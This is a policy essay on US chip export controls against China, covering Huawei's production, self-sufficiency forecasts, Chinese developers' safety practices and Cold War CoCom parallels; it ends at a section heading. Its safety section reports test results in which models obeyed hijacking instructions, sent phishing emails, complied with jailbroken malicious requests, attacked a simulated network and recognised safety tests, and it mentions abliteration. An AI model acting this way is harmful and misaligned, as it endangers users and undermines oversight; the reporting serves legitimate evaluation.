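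Software is another obstacle. Huawei's CANN, which programmers use to run AI on Ascend chips, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (The Straits Times, September 2026) reported that leading Chinese developers still trained mostly on Nvidia chips and used Chinese ones to run the finished models. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs to run its models, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for the whole of 2026.

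Some widely quoted figures make Chinese production look larger than it is. Tao reports that SMIC's total capacity is 1.12 million eight-inch-equivalent wafers a month, but Patel and colleagues expected only about 60,000 larger wafers a month of advanced capacity in 2026, roughly an eighth of the total after adjusting for wafer size. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports a plan for 1.6 million dies, but each 910C chip contains two dies, so the number of finished chips would be smaller.

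### The 4 per cent forecast

McGuire also made the most quoted forecast of Chinese output. Writing for CFR in December 2025, he projected that Huawei would produce about 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic repeated the figures in a policy paper in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*.

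Those percentages come from McGuire's high case, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. His median case is under 3 per cent, falling to 1 per cent. McGuire is defending controls he helped to write, but Epoch AI reaches a similar result by adding up memory supplies. It estimates just under 4 per cent for 2026, with 6 per cent at the top of its range. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

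Investors are more hopeful. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chip Stocks Rally as US Export Curbs Spur Demand* (2026) cites market expectations that Huawei's capacity will rise from tens of thousands of chips a month to more than 100,000, or even several hundred thousand. Huawei's 960 chip should be twice as powerful as its predecessor, the 950. If Huawei made 300,000 chips a month, half of them 950s and half 960s, it would produce about 2.7 million H100-equivalents a year. That is 12 per cent of what Nvidia is making in 2026, and Nvidia will make more in 2027.

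Bernstein Research projects that Chinese companies' share of the country's AI chip market will rise from 17 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2027, and that capacity will exceed demand by 2028, according to Forkast. But a ban on imports raises the domestic share even if local factories make no more chips. If a country makes 1 million chips and imports 3 million, its domestic share is 25 per cent. If the imports stop, its share rises to 100 per cent, but it has only a quarter as many chips.

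Forecasts of Chinese chip production can also be too low. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Ascend production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei found more foreign memory, because CXMT could supply enough memory for only 250,000 to 300,000 chips. Epoch AI now estimates that production nearly doubled. Huawei had designed the 950PR to use slower memory that Chinese factories could already make in quantity. This didn't end the shortage, because the 950PR suits only part of the work of running a model, but it shows how forecasters who focus on one bottleneck can easily miss a way around it. Huawei has since brought the first version of the 960 forward by nine months, to early 2027 (Ma 2026, *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*).

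### Did the controls cause the push for self-sufficiency?

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before October 2022. "Made in China 2025", an industrial plan from 2015, set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years. CXMT dates from 2016, according to SemiAnalysis, and Huawei launched the Ascend series in 2018, according to Caixin Global (2025). A useful estimate therefore compares how quickly the industry developed before and after the first chip rule.

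| | Before October 2022 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| National chip fund | 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 | 344 billion yuan in 2024 |
| Huawei's spending on chipmaking machines | Almost nothing | $7.3 billion in 2024 |
| Domestic share of the AI chip market | About 5%, if Nvidia held the 95% Jensen Huang has claimed | 17% in 2023, with 55% projected for 2027 |
| Buying rules | 2019 order to clear foreign computers from government offices; September 2022 order for state companies to replace foreign software by 2027 | 2025 guidance against Nvidia's H20; 2025 ban on foreign AI chips in state-funded data centres |

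The national fund's 2024 round was only 15 per cent larger than its earlier growth would have predicted. The second round was 47 per cent larger than the first, and another rise of that size would have produced about 300 billion yuan. This is a crude test, since two earlier rounds are too few to establish a trend, and local governments and companies also spend heavily on chips.

The buying rules were also already moving away from foreign products before the first chip rule. The order on foreign software came a month earlier, so it cannot have been a response to that rule, but it could have been a response to the earlier American measures against ZTE and Huawei. Those measures also help explain Huawei's factories, because Huawei had lost access to TSMC two years before the chip rule.

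The controls probably made the most difference by increasing private demand for Chinese chips. Years of subsidy had achieved little. IC Insights, a market research firm, estimated that factories in China made 16.7 per cent of the chips the country used in 2021, up from 12.7 per cent a decade earlier. Those figures cover every kind of chip and include foreign-owned factories. Chinese AI companies had little reason to accept worse domestic chips and immature software until the controls restricted what they could buy from Nvidia.

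### Chip bans and equipment bans work in opposite directions

A ban on chips creates customers for Huawei, while a ban on equipment or memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. A government could choose either policy without the other.

| | Equipment and memory on sale | Equipment and memory banned |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips on sale | Chinese chipmakers can expand but must compete with Nvidia | Chinese chipmakers lack both customers and machines |
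| Nvidia chips banned | Fastest route to independence | Plenty of customers but slow production |

Washington's policy since 2022 has mostly been in the bottom right-hand corner. Demand for domestic chips has grown in that time. Fortune (2025) reported a 4,300 per cent rise in revenue at the Chinese chip designer Cambricon while Washington was restricting the H20. AsiaOne (2026) reported that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers after the November 2026 rule on remote access.

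Chinese AI chips are also clearly in short supply. Huawei recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent, telling customers that components were scarce. Cambricon wants to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but Tom's Hardware notes that it needs the same SMIC wafers as Huawei and faces the same memory shortage. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that the curbs both push Chinese companies towards local chips and slow their AI development, and that Tencent and Alibaba have warned of delays.

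Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could have produced more than 5 million Ascend 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough memory for all the processors SMIC could make. That is about 4 million H100-equivalents, four and a half times Epoch AI's estimate of actual output. If Huawei's output doubles every year, the memory shortage has set it back by log2(4.5), or a little over two years. This is closer to an upper limit than a central estimate, because it assumes that SMIC would have given Huawei all its advanced capacity.

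Gaps in allied controls weaken equipment bans. Patel and colleagues found that Japan and the Netherlands often match American controls six months late or not at all, and that Chinese companies use these gaps to order years' worth of machines. Chinese toolmakers also gain new customers each time controls tighten. SiCarrier, a company Huawei set up to copy foreign machines, has raised $2.8 billion.

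Controls can also change which technology China develops. Huawei plans to stack layers of processor, a method it calls LogicFolding, to fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Epoch AI notes that China can still import most of the bonding machines this needs. Huawei is starting with phone chips and doesn't expect an AI chip built this way until 2030. Nvidia should have stacked chips made with a much finer process two years earlier. If Huawei's method works well, though, the equipment controls will have held China back in the 2020s but pushed it towards a stronger position in the 2030s.

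### When would a foreign cutoff stop mattering?

A simple projection needs China's output, its total need for chips and the growth rate of each. Huawei makes about 80 per cent of China's domestic AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so the country's total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies also use about 1 million through foreign clouds, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). Suppose they buy or smuggle another million, which is a guess. China then needs 3.1 million and makes 35 per cent of them. After t years, its share is

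35% × (yearly growth of output ÷ yearly growth of need)^t

Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise 1.6-fold, from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, which implies that its output about doubles every year. The table uses two growth rates for China's chip needs: 2.5-fold a year, which matches the growth in new chips worldwide, and a slower 1.5-fold. A foreign cutoff no longer constrains China once Chinese chips meet 100 per cent of its needs.

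| Growth of need | Growth of Chinese output | Share in 2028 | Share in 2030 | Cutoff stops binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 40% | 46% | About 2042 |
| 1.5-fold | 2-fold | 63% | Over 100% | 2030 |
| 2.5-fold | 1.6-fold | 15% | 6% | Never |
| 2.5-fold | 2-fold | 23% | 15% | Never |

The answer depends as much on how many chips China needs for AI as on how many it can make. If China's need stopped growing, a cutoff would stop being effective in 2028 or 2029, close to when Bernstein expects China's capacity to overtake demand. But if its need grows as fast as the rest of the world's, China becomes more dependent on foreign chips every year, even while its factories double their output.

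The starting share is generous because it counts chips that contain foreign memory. Without those chips, China makes about 20 per cent of what it needs, and the 2030 date moves to 2032. But the 5 million Ascends in Patel and colleagues' calculation would have covered China's entire need in 2026. Selling China memory and machines while banning Nvidia's chips could therefore have ended this form of leverage already.

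A total like this treats every chip as interchangeable. Huawei's chips are much better at running models than at training them, so a cutoff will probably stop hurting Chinese companies' services some years before it stops hurting their frontier research. But if Beijing concentrated its best chips on a single developer, that developer might be able to keep working through a cutoff long before China could supply everyone else.

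### Would selling chips have kept China dependent?

Nvidia's case for selling to China depends on Chinese companies continuing to buy its chips. Supporters of denial reply that Beijing would have built its own supply anyway and used American chips only until that supply was ready. Patel and colleagues take this view, arguing that China wants to control every layer of AI, from silicon to finished models.

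Beijing has discouraged purchases of the H20. In 2025 it also told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips and to remove foreign ones from projects in the early stages of construction, according to Reuters. These orders applied while Washington was willing to allow sales of at least some chips, so a shortage of American chips does not explain them.

McGuire, by contrast, thinks Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a tactic to get better chips. This is awkward for his side of the argument, because a government that would accept better chips might have stayed dependent on them. But after Washington offered the much more powerful H200 in December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million for 2026, and Chinese customs blocked the chips in January. Beijing may be holding out for Blackwell chips, though its rules for state-funded data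 centres suggest that it is serious about self-sufficiency.

Private companies are less committed to domestic chips. They still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, according to Epoch AI. Until November, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance planned to spend money on Nvidia chips and computing services in 2027, even though Chinese officials had discouraged this for more than a year. An American rule then made them redirect part of that money.

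The US probably loses more leverage from some controls than from others. Banning the H20 gave up little leverage, since Beijing soon discouraged companies from buying it. Restricting rentals may have given up more, because Chinese companies were using chips abroad that Washington could have had switched off in a crisis. Huawei already couldn't meet demand before the rule, so much of the redirected money may at first go into higher prices and new factories rather than many more chips.

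## Test whether scarce compute makes Chinese developers less careful

Chinese developers publish much less about safety than the leading American ones, and government testers have found some of their models easier to misuse. A shortage of chips could explain part of this gap, but there is no good evidence that it does. A Chinese company with relatively few chips scores as well on safety as a much richer one, and xAI, which has plenty of chips, scores worse than both.

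### How a shortage could make AI more or less safe

A developer with few chips has to divide them between training, experiments, customers and safety work, and testing needs the fewest. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 ten attempts at their simulated attack on a company network, with up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The ten attempts would cost at most $3,480 at the price CAISI reports for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which is $3.48 per million output tokens. A full set of tests costs far more, but a company that can train a frontier model has enough chips to test it.

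Safety research needs more computing power. To find out whether a new training method makes a model more honest, for example, researchers have to train the model in several ways and compare the results. This takes up chips the company could use for its next product. A shortage also takes up people's time. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists the engineering work of adapting models to Chinese chips as one of the shortage's drawbacks.

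Pressure to release early could do more damage than a lack of chips for testing. If a training run takes four months on scarce chips instead of two, the developer can make up most of the lost time by skipping six weeks of tests.

A company short of chips also has more reason to use distillation, which may pass on a stronger model's skills without its caution. For example, someone collecting examples of good code has no reason to include refusals. Some distillation is also unplanned. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that DeepSeek has said the web pages it collected for training contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. But distillation may also fail to pass on dangerous skills, which would fit K3's weak results at hacking.

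Scarcity can also make AI safer. A developer with fewer chips reaches each dangerous ability later, runs smaller experiments, and can run fewer copies of an agent that misbehaves. The delay is especially useful against misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark, warns that defenders have only a short window before today's best hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. If the chip controls lengthen the gap between American and Chinese models by two to four months, software companies get about that much longer to fix their products, even if Chinese developers take no more care than before.

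### Open weights pass the running costs to others

When a developer publishes a model's weights, users provide the computing power to run it, so a Chinese company can become popular worldwide without building data centres worldwide. But China's chip scarcity then no longer limits how many copies run, which was one of its safety benefits.

The developer also can't take the weights back or stop users from changing them. Abliteration, for example, edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. If Chinese companies publish their weights because compute is scarce, the controls have made misuse easier in this respect.

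The timing is consistent with chip controls pushing Chinese developers toward open release. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes two shocks to these developers in late 2022, the first chip controls in October and ChatGPT in November, after which open-weight models became central to Chinese AI. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* treats open release as a response to the compute shortage and says it also helps spread Chinese chips and technical standards.

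Open release may have other explanations. In November 2026 a joint report by House committees described it as a deliberate strategy, backed by state money, to make other countries dependent on Chinese models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The committees want the US government to support an American alternative, so they have some reason to stress the Chinese government's planning. In the blog post translated by Zhang, the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu supports open release because he thinks everyone should have open and cheap access to the most advanced AI. A company whose model is second best may also find it easier to give the model away than to sell it. Meta did this with its Llama models in 2023, even though it had plenty of chips.

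Comparing Chinese companies is inconclusive. ByteDance, one of China's largest buyers of AI chips, keeps its best models closed, as the scarcity explanation predicts. Alibaba also has many chips, but it has published the weights of hundreds of models while keeping some of its largest ones closed.

Beijing may restrict open release anyway. The Jamestown Foundation expects China may introduce "tiered governance", with closer review of the most capable open models. A July 2026 article in Lawfare suggests that neither Beijing nor Washington will want everyone to have very good hacking tools.

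### What Chinese developers do and publish

SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety test results for 31 of them, or 3.6 per cent, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had results available at or before launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, and a total as large as 857 must include minor variants as well as flagship models.

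DeepSeek, for example, released R1 in January 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety evaluation until September, with the peer-reviewed paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and found it much safer when combined with an external risk control system. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without that system.

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. The institute collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts each graded the companies in the areas they knew best, using fixed standards. The overall score is the average across the six areas, where an A+ counts as 4.3 and an F as 0. The table shows the overall scores and the grades in three of the areas.

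| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.88 | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral (France) | 0.33 | F | F | F |

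The five American companies average 1.78, and the three Chinese companies average 0.74. The Chinese companies' best category is current harms, which includes how models behave in benchmark tests. Zhipu and Alibaba beat both Meta and xAI in that category. All three Chinese companies fail on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and outside checks on those tests.

Some of the difference may come from what companies disclose. The experts worked mainly from public information and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Those companies also have the four lowest scores. Not answering may have lowered their scores, or careless companies may be less likely to answer. The institute tried to reduce bias against Chinese companies by explaining China's rules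 to the experts, one of whom, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing.

None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, a document that sets out which risks a company tests for and what it will do if a model becomes too dangerous. Zhipu had signed an international pledge at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul to publish one by the next summit, in February 2025. The experts called it "complete passivity" to leave such matters entirely to government guidance.

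In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, also signed domestic safety commitments through the AI Industry Alliance of China. The commitments include testing models for weaknesses before release and maintaining safety teams. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) quotes the researcher Scott Singer, who sees "a surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading Chinese and American developers. It adds that the Communist Party's goals limit what companies and scientists can do, and that some of what the state means by AI safety would be unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

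The safety teams appear to be small. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) estimates that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and harm reduction. CMLKevin and Sun run a Chinese AI safety community and know employees at several of these companies. They are also seeking funding to audit training tasks, which gives them a reason to stress the shortage of staff.

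Practice has improved since the experts graded the companies:

- ByteDance reportedly created a top-level department for AI data and safety in August (TechNode's *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department* (2026)). In October its research unit, Seed, set up an Alignment & Preparedness team and began recruiting ten researchers (AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026)).
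- Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot took steps to limit its Kimi models' usefulness for hacking. Both are reported in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from a Beijing organisation that follows safety work in the country.

Concordia AI also runs a monitoring platform that combines tests of models' dangerous abilities with tests of their safeguards. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August its risk indices had multiplied several times over as more models crossed a key threshold. The platform covers both American and Chinese models, so the rise is not evidence about Chinese developers in particular.

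### What government testers found

In September 2025 CAISI tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from a user's task. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords in a simulated office. With a common jailbreak, a prompt meant to make a model ignore its rules, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

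Zhipu's GLM-5.2 did better in July 2026. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. An automated system that invented new attacks needed more tries to hijack GLM-5.2 than to hijack other open-weight models, but fewer than it needed for closed American models.

The same assessment tested whether the model would help someone do harm:

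- Hacking requests: CAISI asked 30 questions with a clearly malicious purpose, with and without jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them.
- Hacking tasks: CAISI then gave it ten jobs that involved building a working attack on a known software flaw, without stating a malicious purpose. It never refused.
- Biology: GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

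Kimi K3 showed the same weakness on hacking tasks later that month. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed the simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in.

CAISI has an interest in the outcome. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the chip controls. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the DeepSeek results to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But CAISI describes its methods and reported where GLM-5.2 did well, and a British institute shared the work on K3.

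The GLM-5.2 comparison also tested the models under different conditions. The American models ran with the filters their developers add to the public service. CAISI ran the Chinese models from downloaded weights on its own servers, without any filters Zhipu uses for its own customers. Testing without those filters is right for someone worried about criminals downloading the model, but it doesn't fully measure how careful Zhipu is.

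Models can also behave better when they recognise a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can do this. American models often can too, which makes test results less reliable for both countries' models.

### Rules that apply whatever chips a company has

Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to assess its security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. A standard from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, describes the tests. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The model must give acceptable answers to at least 90 per cent of a sample of 1,000 questions. It must also refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no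 more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

The 31 risks are mostly about political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and people's legal rights. The standard sets no pass mark for refusing to help with biological weapons or for staying under human control. The registration rule also doesn't apply to models that a company uses only internally, even though these can be its most capable ones.

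Chinese officials discuss these larger dangers. According to Concordia AI, the regulator highlighted loss of control and AI-assisted biological threats in September 2026, and TC260 issued the third version of its safety framework the same month. The framework is non-binding guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* reported in 2025 that the regulator had avoided rushing out new binding rules and was relying on TC260 to keep its influence.

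Other official work concentrates on more immediate problems. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report from a state-affiliated think tank that gave loss of control a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. A later plan for AI agents proposes eight safety standards, mainly about data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and failures that spread between systems, though it also includes limits on how far agents may act alone (Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*). The state institute CAICT runs broader safety assessments, but companies register for them voluntarily, and it published most of its 2025 results without naming the models, according to the newsletter ChinAI.

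These rules are another possible explanation for the gap. Chinese companies already train their models to refuse thousands of questions, so they have enough chips to teach refusals. If their models refuse political questions more reliably than dangerous biological ones, that is probably because the regulator tests for the first and not the second, and more Nvidia chips wouldn't change what it tests.

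### Looking for the effect of scarcity

If a shortage of chips made Chinese developers careless, those with more chips should be more careful. Alibaba is far richer than Zhipu, which had revenue of only $105 million in 2025 and is on the US trade blacklist. Yet their safety scores are almost identical, at 0.87 for Alibaba and 0.88 for Zhipu.

Tests by Holistic AI, a company that sells AI oversight software, found no obvious link with wealth either. TechRepublic's *The Chinese AI Surge* gives the share of jailbreak attempts that each model resisted:

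| Model | Developer | Jailbreak attempts resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | Anthropic | 100% |
| MiniMax M2 | MiniMax | 100% |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 87% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | Alibaba | 84% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 42% |
| QwQ 32B | Alibaba | 32% |

MiniMax is much smaller than Alibaba, but its model matched Claude. Alibaba's two models are 52 percentage points apart, so something other than the company's wealth must explain most of that difference.

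ByteDance fits the scarcity explanation better. It has many chips, and its Seed laboratory is the first frontier laboratory in China to set up a dedicated alignment and preparedness department, according to Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026). But the reason given for the department is that models are becoming more capable and independent. ByteDance also has more money, more staff and a larger business abroad than most of its Chinese rivals, and any of these could matter more than its chips.

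A second approach is to follow one company through a supply shock. The US blacklisted Zhipu in January 2025. The Future of Life Institute had given the company a D for safety in December 2024, then gave it an F in July 2025, a D that winter and a D- in July 2026. The fall to an F is what we would expect if scarce compute made Zhipu less careful, but the institute changed its indicators between the first two grades, and the grade returned to a D while Zhipu was still blacklisted.

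The available results can't be used to track DeepSeek's safeguards over time. CAISI measured DeepSeek's safeguards in 2025, but its April 2026 evaluation of V4 Pro covered only capability and cost. Holistic AI's 87 per cent comes from a different test, so the large apparent improvement on DeepSeek's 2025 results may not reflect better safeguards.

American companies with ample compute also differ widely. xAI can use the world's largest AI data centre but scores 0.65, two points below Anthropic, a gap about twice the difference between the American and Chinese averages. Meta fails on existential safety despite a huge computing budget. Mistral comes last, and it faces no ban on buying American chips, though it has far less money for them than the American companies. Ample compute is evidently not enough to make a developer careful. Scarcity could still make a careless developer worse, and nine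 companies are too few to rule that out.

Almost every AI researcher whom the Lawfare writers met in China complained of having too little computing power to train and run models. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount to research on the next generation. DeepSeek's December 2025 technical report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge to a smaller training budget and says the company plans to use more compute for pretraining.

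These complaints are about building better models and serving more customers, not about dropping safety tests. Companies have little reason to admit to dropping a test, so the lack of such complaints doesn't prove that none were dropped. But the complaints suggest that extra chips would go first into capability. CMLKevin and Sun's conversations with employees support this: project leaders want senior researchers to work on capabilities, and companies think slowing down development would cost too much. Selling them more chips would remove neither reason, and faster rivals might strengthen the second.

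The November 2026 rule on remote access may provide a better test, because it affects companies that rent a lot of computing power abroad more than those that rent little. ByteDance announced its safety team just before the rule. If the team fills its ten posts and ByteDance publishes more test results while its supply of chips shrinks, scarcity will seem to have little effect. If ByteDance cuts the team or tests its models less before release, while companies that rent little do neither, critics of the controls will have direct evidence, which they now lack, that scarcity makes developers less careful.

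## Compare with Western technology controls on the Soviet Union

Chip controls have been in place for only four years, which is too short a time to show how denying a rival technology affects the rivalry in the long run. Western governments restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Those controls probably kept Soviet electronics a few years further behind than they would have been without them, but had little visible effect on the number of nuclear weapons. Washington and Moscow signed arms control agreements both when the controls were loose and when they were tight. The United States used much of its technical lead to build better weapons.

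### How CoCom worked

In 1949 the United States passed its first peacetime export control law. That year it and its West European allies also set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris. By the end, CoCom's 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) describes CoCom as a gentlemen's agreement. It never became a treaty, because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

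Members kept three lists, covering munitions, nuclear items and dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. They needed unanimous agreement to add an item, or to let one member sell a listed item to a controlled country. A single government could keep an item off the lists or block another member's sale. In practice, members allowed thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union were trying to ease tensions. When the United States requested more exceptions, its allies did too.

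America's allies accepted long export control lists at first. *The Return of Export Controls* (Bown 2023) points to their dependence on American aid, while *Economic Containment* (Mastanduno 1992) gives more weight to the fear of war after North Korea invaded the South in 1950. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America* also describes the Korean War as upending a more cautious American policy. As the fear faded, CoCom cut its lists by nearly half in 1954. Archival research by Tor Egil Førland shows that President Eisenhower himself wanted looser controls.

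CoCom's controls grew after the invasion of South Korea and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, and shrank in calmer years. This history only partly supports Lind and Mastanduno's warning that export controls expand over time. If the chip controls follow the same pattern, a crisis over Taiwan would widen them more than another few years of ordinary rivalry would.

After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, the United States stopped agreeing to exceptions to export controls for the Soviets, and President Reagan tightened enforcement further. In 1982 he also tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. Margaret Thatcher spoke of being "deeply wounded by a friend". European governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan backed down within months.

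By then Europe and Japan had first-rate manufacturers of their own and wanted shorter control lists, according to Bown. Some American officials also wanted to loosen the controls. Multinational Monitor (1987) reported that Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official who had fought for the tightening, blamed this partly on "commercial greed". The members dissolved CoCom in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and lets each government decide on its own exports.

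### Copying IBM

Soviet engineers could design good computers. Sergei Lebedev's BESM-6, which went into production in 1968, did about a million operations a second. But rival ministries built machines that couldn't run one another's programs. In the late 1960s, Soviet planners decided to build a single family of compatible computers, and to copy the design of IBM's System/360 instead of developing their own. Some of the country's leading computer scientists objected, but the planners wanted IBM-compatible machines because they could run programs that Western companies had spent years writing.

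CoCom stopped the Soviet bloc from importing Western computers on a large scale, so the bloc's engineers copied smuggled ones. Their first copies of the IBM System/360 appeared in 1972, seven years after IBM began delivering the original and two years after it announced the successor. The bloc eventually made more than 15,000 of these copies.

Copying gave Soviet factories a common standard, but it also made them start each new generation late. A Soviet version of one American minicomputer came out 11 years after the original. Engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they kept most of its part number, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985). The Pentagon expected copying to take longer as chips became more complex, which would widen the gap. Soviet engineers' own designs survived mainly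 in a few high-performance machines, such as the Elbrus line that followed the BESM-6.

The planners could have kept financing Lebedev's designs, so the embargo doesn't explain their decision to copy. If IBM had been free to sell its computers in Moscow, Soviet designers might have lost their customers even sooner. The controls did keep the Soviet Union from getting good computers in large numbers, and from getting the most powerful ones at all. In 1974 President Nixon raised the limit on computer sales to communist countries but still banned sales of the largest machines, which were useful for designing nuclear weapons and breaking codes. *The Farewell Dossier*, by Weiss, describes this decision, which followed a study he had run.

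Distillation resembles the Soviet copying of IBM computers, because a developer that learns from a rival's finished product can stay close behind but will find it harder to get ahead. The resemblance is limited, since Soviet engineers had to manufacture every copy in worse factories, while a Chinese developer can run a distilled model on any suitable chip.

### The Farewell documents

Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell, gave French intelligence about 4,000 secret documents on the Soviet programme for acquiring Western technology. President Mitterrand told Reagan about him in July 1981. The documents showed that Soviet military industries sent lists of the equipment and papers they wanted to a central commission. The commission then assigned each request to the KGB, military intelligence, trade officials or allied spy services.

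The Office of the Secretary of Defense reported that Soviet collectors obtained about 100,000 documents and 6,000 to 10,000 pieces of hardware a year. This material helped more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year in the early 1980s. In one case, papers on the American F-18 fighter saved the Soviets about five years of radar development and research that would have cost $55 million in the United States.

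Estimates of the savings vary enormously. The Pentagon put them at about $640 million for 1980. *Moscow's Technology Parasites*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, cites estimates given to Congress of far more than $100 billion in total. At the 1980 rate, saving $100 billion would take more than 150 years. The Pentagon's figure covers only some of the acquisitions and mostly counts labour, so the true total was higher, but it is hard to see how it could have been high enough to match the estimates given to Congress.

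Accounts of how often the collectors succeeded are easier to reconcile. The Pentagon said they met about a third of requests each year, while Weiss says the KGB's technology branch met two-thirds to three-quarters of its own requests. If collectors met a third of the outstanding requests every year, after three years they would have met about 70 per cent of any one year's requests, which is within Weiss's range.

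About 70 per cent of the Western items that Soviet agencies targeted and acquired were subject to some form of export control, according to the National Academies' 1987 report *Balancing the National Interest*. The report concluded that the controls still slowed Soviet acquisition and made it more expensive. It also found that export controls can do nothing about espionage, which accounted for many of the most important losses. Similarly, a ban on selling chips doesn't stop anyone from stealing an AI model's weights.

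Weiss proposed using the KGB's shopping list against it. The CIA supplied the KGB's channels with altered products, including faulty computer chips, flawed turbines for a gas pipeline and misleading plans for chemical plants. Weiss thought the operation would succeed even if Moscow discovered it, because Soviet engineers would then distrust everything their spies had collected. Such distrust is useful in economic warfare but sets a bad precedent for sharing safety methods. Chinese regulators have already questioned Nvidia about possible back doors in the H20, and they would have similar reasons to distrust American software for monitoring AI systems.

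### Toshiba, Kongsberg and quieter submarines

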